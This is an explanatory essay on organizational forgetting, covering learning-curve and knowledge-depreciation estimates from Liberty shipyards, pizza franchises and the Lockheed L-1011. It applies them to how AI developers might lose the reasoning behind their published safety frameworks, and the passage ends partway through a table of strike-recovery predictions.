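# Organizational forgetting and how fast AI developers lose the reasoning behind their safety policies

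## How organizational forgetting is measured, and what an AI safety framework contains

Organizational forgetting is an organization's loss of knowledge. A firm can forget even if none of its people do, as when the only machinist who knows how to fit a difficult part takes a job elsewhere. Economists and management researchers have studied the effect mostly in manufacturing, where they can count the hours of work each unit takes, but their results disagree. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge acquired through production depreciates rapidly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the archives on American wartime shipyards and found a much smaller loss than earlier work had reported, possibly zero.

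AI developers face a similar problem. Many have published policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and the steps they will take if they find them. The people who drafted those policies change jobs, and their successors may not know why each rule is there. Estimating how long that knowledge lasts requires methods from the factory studies, the oldest of which is the learning curve.

### The learning curve

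In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs of the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. The curves fell steeply and then more gently, and on logarithmic scales they became straight lines, as Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts. Wright had little to go on: fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. But a straight line on those scales has a simple meaning. Cost falls by the same proportion each time the number of units built doubles. The usual formula is

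L = A·E^(−b)

where L is the labour that one unit takes, A is the labour for the first unit, E is experience (the number of units built so far, counting the present one) and b sets how fast labour falls. Doubling E multiplies L by 2^(−b). Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt a "20 percent learning curve", meaning a fifth less input per doubling of output, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Some writers name the same curve by what remains. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, calls it an 80% curve, on which the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the hundredth about 22,700.

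Real programmes can have steeper learning curves. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the B-17 bomber took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina fitted the classic formula to the plant's monthly figures and estimated b at 0.472, which means labour per airframe fell 27.9 percent with each doubling of cumulative output.

Learning may explain only part of such a fall in cost. Wright listed several causes: workers became more proficient, fewer changes disturbed them, the time spent setting up machines was spread over more units, and better tooling let less skilled people do the job. Mishina notes that these closely match Adam Smith's reasons for the benefits of the division of labour, which depend on the scale of production. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, adds that Wright was careful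 not to call the result a learning curve, and counts only one of Wright's explanations as clearly organizational learning. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, who tested the relationship on wartime production, attributed the fall in cost about equally to experience and to a trend over time. The cause matters for forgetting because a firm keeps its tooling when the workers who used it resign.

In Wright's formula, E can only grow. A plane finished fifteen years ago counts as much as one finished last week, and a plant that shuts for a decade reopens exactly as productive as it was when it closed. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, lists reasons to doubt this: people leave, firms misplace records, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay. Boeing built 747s rapidly in the early 1970s, but the economist Benkard argues in *Learning and Forgetting* that those planes probably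 affected the cost of a 747 twenty years later less than recently finished ones did, since few of the original workers were likely to still be there.

### Letting experience fade

Argote, Beckman and Epple dealt with this by replacing cumulative output with a quantity that can shrink. This is the knowledge stock, a firm's accumulated experience, counted so that old experience may weigh less than new:

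K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock in period t, q(t) is the output of that period, and λ, the retention rate, is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next. The share lost, 1 − λ, is the depreciation rate. The labour formula keeps its shape, with K in the place of E. Written out, the stock is this month's output, plus λ times last month's, plus λ² times that of the month before, and so on back to the start. If λ = 1, every past unit counts in full and the equation gives back Wright's curve. (Benkard's version adds the previous month's output instead of the current month's, which shifts the timing by one step.)

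A retention rate λ is hard to interpret without the length of its period. Suppose λ is 0.95. If the period is a month, the share of the stock that survives a year is 0.95^12, or about 0.54. The firm loses 46 percent over the year, which is less than twelve times 5 percent because each month's loss applies to a smaller stock. If the period is a week, about 7 percent survives the year. The half-life, the time in which half of a stock disappears if nothing replenishes it, is ln 0.5 / ln λ periods. For a monthly λ of 0.95, that is −0.693 / −0.0513, or about 13.5 months.

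A working plant also adds to its stock of experience. If it produces a constant q units a month, the stock rises towards q / (1 − λ), or twenty months' worth of production when λ = 0.95. Near that level, each month's new experience only replaces what is lost that month, and labour per unit stops falling.

Researchers do not observe K directly, so they use records of output and labour hours to find the values of A, b and λ that together best reproduce the hours. The estimated λ therefore combines several processes. Benkard mentions company turnover, workers moving between jobs, literal forgetting and routines that go unpractised, and says the aircraft data cannot show how much of the loss is attributable to individuals. Typically, orders fall and the firm lays people off, then fails to rehire them when orders recover and has to train new workers from the beginning. Benkard also allows that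 a firm might be able to raise its retention rate by spending money on it, so an estimated λ is specific to how one firm managed its people during one period.

*Forgetting and the Learning Curve* describes a laboratory experiment on individual forgetting. Paid subjects spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. Among the 31 who gave usable results, the amount learned and the time elapsed explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. The subjects were also poor judges of how much they still remembered. A factory's λ combines this individual forgetting with the departure of people who still remember what they learned.

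### Why steady production hides forgetting

Suppose a plant finishes one plane a month for three years. The table gives the hours per plane under two invented histories. In the first, hours start at 100,000 and fall 20 percent with each doubling of the plant's knowledge stock, and the plant forgets nothing. In the second, hours start at 107,500 and fall 25 percent with each doubling, but the plant keeps only 95 percent of its knowledge stock from month to month.

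| Month | 20% learning, no forgetting | 25% learning, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80,000 | 81,500 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 62,400 |
| 8 | 51,200 | 48,700 |
| 12 | 44,900 | 42,800 |
| 24 | 35,900 | 35,800 |
| 36 | 31,500 | 33,300 |
| 43, after six idle months | 31,300 | 37,400 |

From the second month to the thirty-sixth, the two plants' labour hours per plane never differ by more than about 6 percent. A late shipment of parts could move the hours by that much, so an analyst with three years of real, noisy data would struggle to tell which plant the data came from. The difference is easier to see after the six-month stoppage, when the plant that forgets nothing resumes where it left off and the other needs almost a fifth more labour per plane.

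Steady production makes forgetting hard to detect, as Benkard points out about military aircraft, the source of most early learning-curve data. A military contractor usually has an order for a known number of identical planes and spreads the work evenly, so its records could fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting as well as a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. In principle, a very long steady run would distinguish the two, because labor hours per plane level off with forgetting and keep falling without it, but hours can also level off because the process has nothing left to improve.

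Commercial production is less steady. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied between 4 and 42 a year. Labour per plane fell until the 112th, which took about a sixth as many hours as the first, and then rose. Cumulative output never falls, so Wright's formula alone cannot produce this rise.

Forgetting can only be detected when output is uneven, but uneven output also makes forgetting hard to isolate. When a plant slows down, its scale of operation and its stock of recent experience shrink together, and either change could raise the hours. Boeing delivered 362 B-17s in March 1944 and only 100 that December, as it converted the Seattle plant to a newer bomber, and labour per airframe rose from its August low of 15,316 hours back up to 21,357. Forgetting might explain the rise, but so might the conversion, or running a large plant at a fraction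 of its capacity. Benkard tried to separate the effects of scale and experience by including the current rate of production in the equation alongside experience. The analysis also had to allow for the introduction of a new model, since workers who are practised on one version of an airliner are partly beginners on the next. Much of the dispute over how fast firms forget is about how well researchers have accounted for these other explanations, because any estimate of λ depends on it.

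### What an AI safety framework contains

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea came in 2023 from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the first company policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The practice began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

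Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the developer must add protections. Each threshold is based on a threat model, an account of how the capability could plausibly lead to catastrophe. The most common threat models concern AI that helps with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Other provisions (a provision here is any single rule, threshold or commitment) cover the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), safeguards on how people may use the model, how often to test, and when to halt deployment or development. All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision. Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.0 by the end of 2025. At each revision, someone has to decide whether to keep old provisions, and it helps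 to know what they were for.

An example helps distinguish the things a developer could lose. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The help must be meaningful "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

Those words are the text of the provision. OpenAI has published them, METR has reprinted them, and no number of resignations will erase them.

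Applying the provision takes skill. Someone has to decide what counts as meaningful help, design tests that draw out everything the model can do, find suitable novices or a substitute for them, and interpret results that fall near the line. How much judgement this takes varies by company. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, whereas Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while these risks are still being understood. How well a qualitative threshold works depends largely on the skill of the people who apply it.

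The provision also has a rationale, which consists of the danger it addresses, the options its drafters rejected and the assumptions they made. The drafters may well have chosen 2021 because a fixed year stops the bar from rising as each generation of AI tools comes to seem normal. But an employee who works this out some years later has only a good guess. The employee cannot tell from the definition whether the drafters considered a later year, or what would have to change in the world before 2021 became the wrong choice.

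A developer can publish text and rationale together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an archive of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around the model's safeguards that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to do the same. The entry records the danger (attackers more sophisticated than those outsiders can simulate), an assumption (that a technical path the company had in mind would work), a target date and the date of completion. Someone who joins the company in 2030 could learn much of the drafters' thinking from it.

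The production studies come closest to measuring skill, but the question here is about rationale. In Benkard's account, hours per plane fall mainly because workers get better at their tasks by repeating them. In chemical plants and semiconductor factories, more of the gain comes from engineers adjusting the process. That is closer to reasoning, but cost data from such a plant still show only that the process runs better, not whether anyone remembers why an engineer chose a particular setting.

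So a retention rate from a factory does not carry over to a safety framework unchanged. In the equation, production renews skill by adding q(t) each period. Testing each new model gives a team the same kind of practice, but the team could apply the 2021 baseline to twenty models without once discussing why that year was chosen, which would do nothing to renew its knowledge of the reasons. The loss would also be harder to notice. Fading skill shows up in the accounts as extra hours, whereas a forgotten rationale may cause no trouble until somebody proposes dropping the provision and nobody in the room can say what it was meant to prevent. These differences suggest that reasons could disappear faster than the factory figures imply. However, a page or two of writing can preserve most of a rationale, which is not true of a riveter's speed.

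## The case that firms forget quickly

Some published estimates imply that a firm that stopped work for a year would lose almost everything it had learned. The best-known estimate comes from American shipyards in the Second World War, and a study of pizza stores found an even faster loss. An aircraft plant with much more detailed records lost knowledge more slowly, but still lost more than a third of its knowledge stock in a year.

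### Liberty ships

American yards built Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, in large numbers to one standard design. Argote, Beckman and Epple studied 13 of these yards month by month. The standard design removes one difficulty in studying aircraft production, where a switch to a new model can make hours per plane jump.

Wright's formula explains how much labour a unit takes. The shipyard equation instead explains how much a yard produces:

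q = C·H^α·W^β·K^γ

In this equation, q is the yard's output in a month, H its labour hours, W the number of shipways (the berths where a yard assembles hulls) and K its knowledge stock. C is a constant, and the exponents set how strongly hours, shipways and knowledge each raise output. If γ, the exponent on K, is above zero, a yard with more knowledge produces more from the same hours and shipways. K shrinks by the factor λ each month and grows with new production, so fitting the equation to the records estimates both λ and the exponents.

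Such a fit can detect forgetting because yards with the same total output may have built their ships at different times. Suppose two yards each finished fifty ships in ten months. One finished five a month, while the other finished ten a month for five months, then ran out of steel and finished none for the next five. Under Wright's formula, both have fifty ships of experience. With a monthly λ of 0.75, the steady yard has a knowledge stock equivalent to 18.9 ships and the idle yard has one equivalent to 7.2. If the idle yard needs far more hours per ship once the steel arrives, a λ below 1 will fit its records better than cumulative output does.

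The value of λ that best fitted the real yards was 0.75 a month. At that rate, a yard that stops production loses half its stock of knowledge in about ten weeks and keeps 3.2 percent after a year. A modest error in the monthly figure would change the yearly one a good deal. A λ of 0.85 would leave about 14 percent after a year and a λ of 0.65 less than 1 percent, though forgetting is fast at any of these values.

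Several other things could make recent output look more valuable than old output. A busy yard may need fewer hours per ship because it is working on a larger scale. Methods and supplies may have improved across the whole industry as the war went on, regardless of what any single yard had learned. Speeding up or slowing down production takes extra hours in the months when output changes. The equation might also have the wrong shape. If the gains from experience tail off sooner than a straight line on logarithmic scales allows, an analyst could mistake the shortfall for forgetting. Argote, Beckman and Epple checked for all four and still found rapid depreciation.

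Yards could forget this much and still build at the speed that made them famous. A yard that loses a quarter of its stock of knowledge each month and builds at a constant rate holds the equivalent of four months' production (1 / 0.25), and it can perform very well on that while it keeps building. It has no reserve to carry it through a long gap, but it would recover fast afterward. After an idle year, six months at the old pace would bring the stock back to about 83 percent of its former level.

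A later analysis of Liberty ships produced nearly the same number. *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation* (Grubler and Nemet, 2012), which reviews such estimates, reports that Kim and Seo (2009) found a loss of about 26 percent a month, leaving about three quarters of the stock. Kim and Seo used a different model, with separate rules for gaining and losing knowledge. That matters because a Purdue dissertation, *Learning assessment and depreciation in learning*, discusses potential problems with the 1990 formula and proposes a replacement. Still, any faults in the wartime records could affect both Liberty ship analyses, and Thompson found a much lower rate after rebuilding the data from archives.

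### Pizza stores

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, looked for the same effect in a very different business, pizza franchises. They collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by ten franchisees of the same corporation. Unit costs fell significantly as a store gained experience, but the knowledge behind the fall depreciated rapidly.

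The loss was about half the stock every month. Grubler and Nemet give a range of 25 to 50 percent a month for the early studies, with the shipyards at the lower end. Losing half in a month means a weekly λ of about 0.85, and at that rate roughly one four-thousandth of the stock is left after a year. A store with steady sales would have gained seven-eighths of its knowledge stock in the previous three months, even if it had been open for a decade.

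In a footnote, Benkard puts the two earlier retention estimates, for ships and for pizza, between 0.75 and 0.85 and concludes that 5 to 15 percent of experience lasted from year to year. That would be about right if both figures were monthly, but the pizza figure is weekly, so the pizza stores forgot far faster than the footnote suggests.

Darr and colleagues also found that knowledge passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, although all 36 belonged to one chain and presumably worked from the same corporate procedures. What the stores learned beyond those procedures seems to have stayed with each owner's managers and staff, so most of it was probably never written down, which would help explain why it disappeared so fast. Staff turnover in businesses of this kind can reach 300 percent a year, according to Grubler and Nemet, though whether departures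 cause the forgetting is disputed.

### The Lockheed L-1011

Benkard's data, unlike that of the earlier studies, showed the labour that went into each plane over years when output swung widely. The records were complete for 238 of the 250 L-1011s. Lockheed sold the airliner in four models. The original made up 65 percent of production, and two variants with the same fuselage made up another 15 percent. The L-1011-500, which Lockheed built from 1978, accounted for the rest. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different layout for the cargo hold and galleys, so workers could not build it exactly as they had built the others.

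Wright's formula fits the first 112 planes well. Labour per plane fell by about 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, to a low of 226,000 hours. If the same curve had continued to the 238th plane, labour per plane would have dropped by almost another third. Instead it rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. The formula cannot fit a fall followed by a rise, so when Benkard applied it to all 238 planes, the estimated learning rate fell to 18 percent. The resulting curve falls too slowly for the early planes and keeps falling across many of the later ones, when labour per plane was rising.

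A knowledge stock can fall while cumulative output rises. Suppose a plant has finished three planes a month for many years and keeps 96 percent of its stock from month to month, which is Benkard's estimate for Lockheed. Its stock stands at 75 planes' worth of experience. Orders then collapse, and for two years it finishes one plane every two months. It has built twelve more planes, but its stock has shrunk to 36. Using Benkard's estimate of 0.63 for the exponent b, which links experience to labour, each plane now takes 59 percent more labour hours. Something similar happened to Lockheed in the late 1970s, when a recession in air travel cut its production to very low rates.

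Benkard considered other explanations for the rise. The machinists' union was on strike for the last three months of 1977, just as hours began to climb, but the peak came more than two years after the strike ended. If Lockheed had been hoarding labour, keeping workers on the payroll with too little to do, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. There was no stable effect of scale either, since hours fell as output rose in the first half of the programme but rose with output in the second.

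The table shows how much of the variation in labour each explanation does not account for. The figures are sums of squared errors, out of a total of 33.7, so a lower number means a closer fit. Benkard cautions that they are only an approximate guide with this estimation method, so adding a variable can increase the error.

| What the equation includes | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Cumulative output alone | 15.0 |
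| Cumulative output and production rate | 11.0 |
| The same, plus the cost of changing the rate | 15.8 |
| Cumulative output, production rate and calendar time | 5.4 |
| Cumulative output, production rate and a penalty for building two kinds of plane at once | 2.4 |
| Knowledge stock and production rate | 2.9 |
| The same, with incomplete carry-over between models | 2.3 |

Adding calendar time to the model improves the fit a great deal, but only by implying that the plant's technology got steadily worse, so Benkard rejected it. The closest rival explanation, a penalty for building two kinds of plane at once, fits almost as well as the best forgetting model, so Benkard used the timing of changes in labour hours to choose between them. For about two years after Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, that plane took more and more labour to build, even though the plant was speeding up and the range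 of planes had not changed. A fixed penalty would have raised the hours only once, and it also fails to reproduce the first upturn and the later peak. The case for forgetting over this rival therefore rests on how labour hours changed over a few years at one manufacturer.

The best-fitting model includes both forgetting and incomplete carry-over between types. Each plane adds one unit of experience for its own type and only 0.70 of a unit for the other. The first L-1011-500 therefore needed about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the original type would have (0.70^(−0.63) = 1.25). If Lockheed had then built the two types in equal numbers, both would have continued to need about 11 percent more labour than if it had built only one type.

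Carry-over also changes the estimate of forgetting. Without it, Benkard's monthly λ was 0.952, which means 55 percent of the stock survives a year. With it, λ was 0.960 and 61 percent survives. The L-1011-500 arrived while forgetting was already pushing labour hours up, so a model that ignored the new plane counted the whole rise as forgetting. Any other unmeasured cause of extra labour at a time of low output would have the same effect, so some of the faster estimates may be too fast.

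Cause and effect could also run backwards. A problem in the factory would raise Lockheed's costs, and the company might then raise its prices and sell fewer planes. Low output would coincide with high labour per plane even if workers had forgotten nothing. Benkard guarded against this by using variables that affect demand or costs from outside the company, including world GDP, oil and aluminium prices, and the general manufacturing wage. These can change how many planes Lockheed builds without directly changing how well its workers build them. Estimates without the correction led to essentially the same conclusions.

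The resulting λ has a standard error of only 0.003, making it more precise than the earlier estimates for ships and pizza. If the model is right, between 57 and 66 percent of the stock survives a year. Benkard still thought the loss surprisingly high and offered some reasons. Workers might spend up to four weeks on one assembly, so they repeated some tasks only rarely and had time to forget them in between. Drafting a safety framework is an even rarer task for most of the people who do it. An unusual union contract also moved workers between jobs. Lockheed had to fill openings from inside if it could, even if that meant retraining someone, and then fill the vacated job the same way. During layoffs, senior workers could displace junior ones down the ranks. One opening could move as many as ten people. Lockheed's managers told Benkard that the company had brought on the 1977 strike to try to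 break this rule, and that it had given in.

The contract makes the L-1011 a less typical case than its prominence in the literature suggests. It also means that some knowledge was lost without anyone leaving the company, since an experienced riveter who moves to another station has little use there for what they learned in the old job. Reorganizing a safety team could cause the same kind of loss.

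Benkard's figures show Lockheed's output varying between 4 and 42 planes a year with no extended halt, so a slowdown was enough to produce the rise. Grubler and Nemet instead say that Lockheed halted production for an extended period and fired the plant's entire staff.

### Lost experience and lost performance

A firm that loses 39 percent of its knowledge stock does not become 39 percent worse at its work. The exponent b determines how much the loss matters. After n periods without production, labour per unit rises by a factor of

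λ^(−bn)

For the L-1011, a year without production leaves 0.96^12, or 61 percent, of the experience. Raising 0.61 to the power −0.63 gives about 1.36, so a plane that took 300,000 hours before the break would take about 408,000 after it, 36 percent more. Each hour of work would achieve about 27 percent less.

The same loss of experience does less damage when the exponent, b, is smaller. On Wright's 20 percent curve, where b is 0.32, losing 39 percent of the stock raises labour by only 17 percent. Comparing how much different industries suffer from forgetting therefore requires b as well as their depreciation rates.

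The formula is unreliable after very large losses. If 3.2 percent of the stock is left, as in an idle shipyard, and b is 0.63, labour per unit should be almost nine times what it was. As the stock approaches zero, the predicted hours grow without limit. A real firm that had forgotten everything would presumably need about as many hours as it took for its first unit, perhaps fewer because it would still have its drawings and tools. The 3.2 percent is best read as the weight old production deserves in the equation, rather than as a measurement of what was left in a yard after a year's closure.

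Recovery is as slow as the loss. When production resumes at its old steady rate, the gap between the stock and its former level shrinks by the same 4 percent a month. After its idle year, the aircraft plant needs 36 percent more labour than before. A year after restarting, it still needs about 19 percent more, and after two years about 10 percent.

Forgetting also makes the pace of work matter, because a firm on a faster schedule has forgotten less of its experience at any one time. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built only one model, at about 20 planes a year, the average plane would have taken some 374,000 hours of labour. At 40 a year, it would have taken some 325,000 hours, or 13 percent less.

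### How far the result extends

Another fast estimate comes from the Californian wind boom of the 1980s and 1990s. Grubler and Nemet summarize a 2012 study by Nemet, which found that operators got better at running wind farms with practice, but that the half-life of what they learned was under three months. Many companies went bankrupt, employees left often, and in the rush to build, few firms probably recorded the results of their trials carefully. The wind was also seasonal, so the turbines produced very little from September to March.

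The table puts the estimates on a common scale. The yearly figures assume that nothing replenishes the stock.

| Setting | Study | Survives a month | Survives a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza stores | Darr and colleagues | about 50% | about 0.02% | about 1 month |
| Liberty ships | Kim and Seo | 74% | 3% | 2.3 months |
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75% | 3% | 2.4 months |
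| Californian wind farms | Nemet | under 80% | about 6% or less | under 3 months |
| L-1011 airliner | Benkard | 96% | 61% | 17 months |

The L-1011's half-life is at least five times as long as any other in the table. It is also the only case with a separate labour record for each unit. If better data tend to lower the estimated rate of forgetting, the true rates for ships and pizza stores could be well below the published ones. But an aircraft manufacturer and a pizza store need not forget at the same speed, and the order of the table is roughly what one would expect from how long people stay in such jobs.

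The studies also have more in common than their settings suggest. Argote and Epple worked on both the shipyard and pizza studies, and Benkard used their formula. David and Brachet (2011) point out in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* that this formula gives the experience of workers who have left the same weight as that of workers who have stayed. An error in the formula would therefore affect more than one study, although Kim and Seo's result suggests that the speed of forgetting in the shipyards does not depend on the formula alone.

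Benkard did not expect forgetting to matter in every industry where firms learn. The only cases known at the time were aircraft, ships and franchise stores. In all three, the work was labour-intensive, individual workers seemed to do much of the learning, and turnover was fairly high. Benkard suggested that these features might be signs of a firm that forgets quickly, but noted that nobody had tested the idea. A safety team at an AI developer would probably have all of them, because its work depends on the judgement of a small number of people who often change jobs.

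None of these estimates measures whether a firm remembers its own decisions. The nearest thing to evidence is an anecdote from a workshop on renewable energy strategy that Grubler attended at a large energy company. A group of managers there did not know that the company had once invested in solar power and biofuels and had since sold those businesses. Grubler and Nemet connect this with the practice of rotating managers through different jobs. A single workshop gives no depreciation rate, and the company presumably still had the contracts and accounts. But the managers discussing whether to invest in renewable energy did not know there was an earlier decision to look up.

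## The case that measured forgetting is small or spurious

Critics of these estimates accept that people forget but doubt that the equations measure it. A factor missing from the equation, such as new machinery, late parts or a change of product, may make work easier in months when recent output is high, or harder when it is low. The best-fitting λ can then be below 1 even if the firm forgot nothing, a problem economists call omitted-variable bias. Researchers who obtained records of such factors have found much less forgetting, and sometimes none.

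### What the shipyard equation left out

The Liberty ships had a standard design, so they looked like ideal evidence of how much shipbuilders learn from experience, and in 1993 the economist Robert Lucas praised "the cleanness of the experiment". Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, checked this against archival records from the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles. Calship used 1.73 million hours of labour on its first Liberty ship and about 475,000 on its last, and economists had attributed falls like this mainly to experience.

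Earlier studies had no figures for equipment. Leonard Rapping in 1965, and later Argote, Beckman and Epple, counted shipways instead, but the number of ways at any one yard hardly changed while the equipment around them changed a great deal. Workers assembled large sections of each ship inland and then lifted them onto the way, so cranes, welding machines and workshop space affected how fast a yard could build. The government approved $9.1 million for Calship's first 14 ways and their facilities, only a third of what it eventually authorized. It added $2.8 million for workshops and automatic welding in January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, and $1.9 million for larger cranes and welding equipment in June, after 50 keels.

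Experience and equipment therefore grew together at Calship, where the correlation between the logarithms of cumulative output and authorized investment was 0.91. In Rapping's equation, 1 percent more cumulative output goes with 0.30 percent more production at Calship. If investment replaces cumulative output in the equation, 1 percent more investment goes with 0.34 percent more production. Someone who has only the output records will mistake the effect of the equipment for learning. Thompson points to a similar confusion at a chemical company, where Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen compared more than a thousand products. Differences in how fast the products improved came largely from how much the company researched ways to make them, and it did more of this research for products it had already made in large quantities.

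Managers may need experience to know what equipment to buy, in which case the investment is itself a product of learning. Thompson responds that Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on January 16, 1942, the day the government authorized the $2.8 million, and a contract for 60 more on June 16, the day it authorized the $1.9 million. The war prompted the spending, regardless of what the yard had learned by then. But someone still had to choose which machines to buy, and experience probably guided some of those choices, though not always Calship's own. An admiral on the Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, went from yard to yard describing what worked better elsewhere.

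Leaving equipment out of the data can also make a yard appear to forget. In a hypothetical yard where nobody learns or forgets anything, workers build four ships a month for a year, then get cranes that let the same workforce build eight. Output per hour doubles once and stays there. Between the sixth and twelfth months after the cranes arrive, cumulative output grows by half, from 96 ships to 144. A knowledge stock with a monthly λ of 0.75 grows by only 8 percent over the same period, because it is already close to its new steady level. It therefore follows the yard's productivity much more closely than cumulative output does. An analyst who did not know about the cranes could easily conclude that the yard forgets a quarter of what it knows every month.

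The quality of the ships also changed. In January 1943 the day-old tanker *Schenectady* broke in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships from Calship, 63 developed fractures, and the risk was higher for those built with less labour. Among ships begun before a set of design changes in the spring of 1943, the probability of a fracture rose from about zero to almost a third as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. Some welders, whose employers paid bonuses for speed, had filled joints with loose metal and welded over the top.

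Quality explained little of the gain in productivity. Thompson estimated that the expected loss from fractures was at most 3 percent of the labour the first ships had needed. But counting ships without regard to quality could also lead researchers to overstate forgetting. If yards took more care after the *Schenectady*, hours per ship would have risen even if no one had forgotten how to build one.

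Thompson then divided Calship's whole improvement among its causes and found almost nothing left for learning. This goes further than the method can support. Hours fell 45 percent over the first twenty ships, and the paper attributes all of that to the yard still being under construction, although no records show how much delay this caused. For the later ships, the equation includes equipment and employment but leaves out experience. It also uses cumulative output to help estimate the effect of equipment, which is valid only if experience has no effect of its own on hours. Equipment and experience move so closely together that the equipment term in Thompson's equation will absorb the effect of experience, just as the experience term in Rapping's absorbed the effect of equipment.

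The published version, Thompson (2001), also titled *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, makes the narrower claim that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital and that the yards achieved part of the gain by letting quality fall. Even this casts doubt on the fast estimate of forgetting, which depends on the same crude measure of equipment. In the extreme case where experience has no effect on productivity, every value of λ fits the records equally well, so λ has no meaning.

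### A lower rate for the same ships

The 2007 paper moved from learning to forgetting. With more material from the National Archives, Thompson could account for the mix of ships each yard built and try several formulas for the learning curve. The choice of formula can matter a lot. *Learning assessment and depreciation in learning* notes that one common method uses the average labour over all units so far instead of the labour for each unit, and that this method can produce a statistically significant learning effect from random numbers.

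The mix of ships matters because the yards built other ships besides Liberty ships. The table gives figures from Thompson's 1997 paper for the four largest yards. The hours are for a single Liberty ship.

| Yard | Liberty ships | Other ships | Fewest hours | Hours for the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 131 | 406,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 89 | 302,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 124 | 412,000 | 465,000 |
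| Oregon | 330 | 133 | 294,000 | 530,000 |

All four yards needed more labour for their last Liberty ship than for their quickest, from 13 percent more at Bethlehem-Fairfield to 80 percent more at Oregon. Comparing against each yard's record exaggerates the rise, but Wright's formula predicts no rise. Either forgetting or a change of product would explain it. Calship started preparing in April 1943 to build the Victory ship, which was heavier and more complex, and delivered its last Liberty thirteen months later. A yard in the middle of such a change finishes fewer Liberty ships and may also need more hours for each, and an analyst who does not know what else the yard is building will mistake this for forgetting.

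After accounting for the mix of ships, Thompson found rates of forgetting far below the earlier estimates, and possibly zero. The physicist César Hidalgo puts the rate at 3 to 6 percent a month in a passage from *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), quoted in the online essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. That is probably not the full range, because Thompson's abstract allows for zero. Hidalgo adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is right for 6 percent a month, but at 3 percent it would take almost two years.

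If Hidalgo's range is roughly correct, between 48 and 69 percent of a shipyard's knowledge stock would survive a year without production, compared with 3 percent in the 1990 study. The corrected range would include Benkard's estimate of 61 percent for the L-1011 aircraft plant, and evidence from two industries would then support a moderate rate of forgetting. If the shipyards actually forgot nothing, the L-1011 looks more exceptional, and its unusual union contract becomes a more likely explanation for the forgetting measured there.

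### What happens after a strike

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) challenge the L-1011 estimate in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, where they set out to show that other explanations account for the aircraft data at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the cost of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew how changes in orders affected an assembly line. The three compared the cost of building MD-80s and L-1011s in the months before and after strikes.

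Workers stop practising their jobs during a strike, but Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?* that supervisors and managers take over on the line, so whatever those managers and supervisors know about production stays in use. Planes should cost noticeably more after a strike if a firm's experience fades quickly once its usual workforce stops practising, but costs should soon return to normal if its management also holds that experience. At both companies, costs rose slightly just before and just after the strikes, then quickly returned to their usual level. Kleiner and colleagues attributed the small increase to individual workers forgetting and saw no evidence of organizational forgetting.

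How much this counts against forgetting depends on how large a rise we should expect. The table shows what the knowledge-stock formula predicts for a plant that has long built planes at a steady rate, stops for three months and then resumes its old pace. The calculation uses Benkard's exponent of 0.63 to convert lost experience into extra labour.

| Monthly λ | Extra labour as work resumes | Six months later | A year later |
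|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | none | none | none |
| 0.96 (L-1011 estimate) | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.75 (1990 shipyard estimate) | 72% | 7% | 1% |

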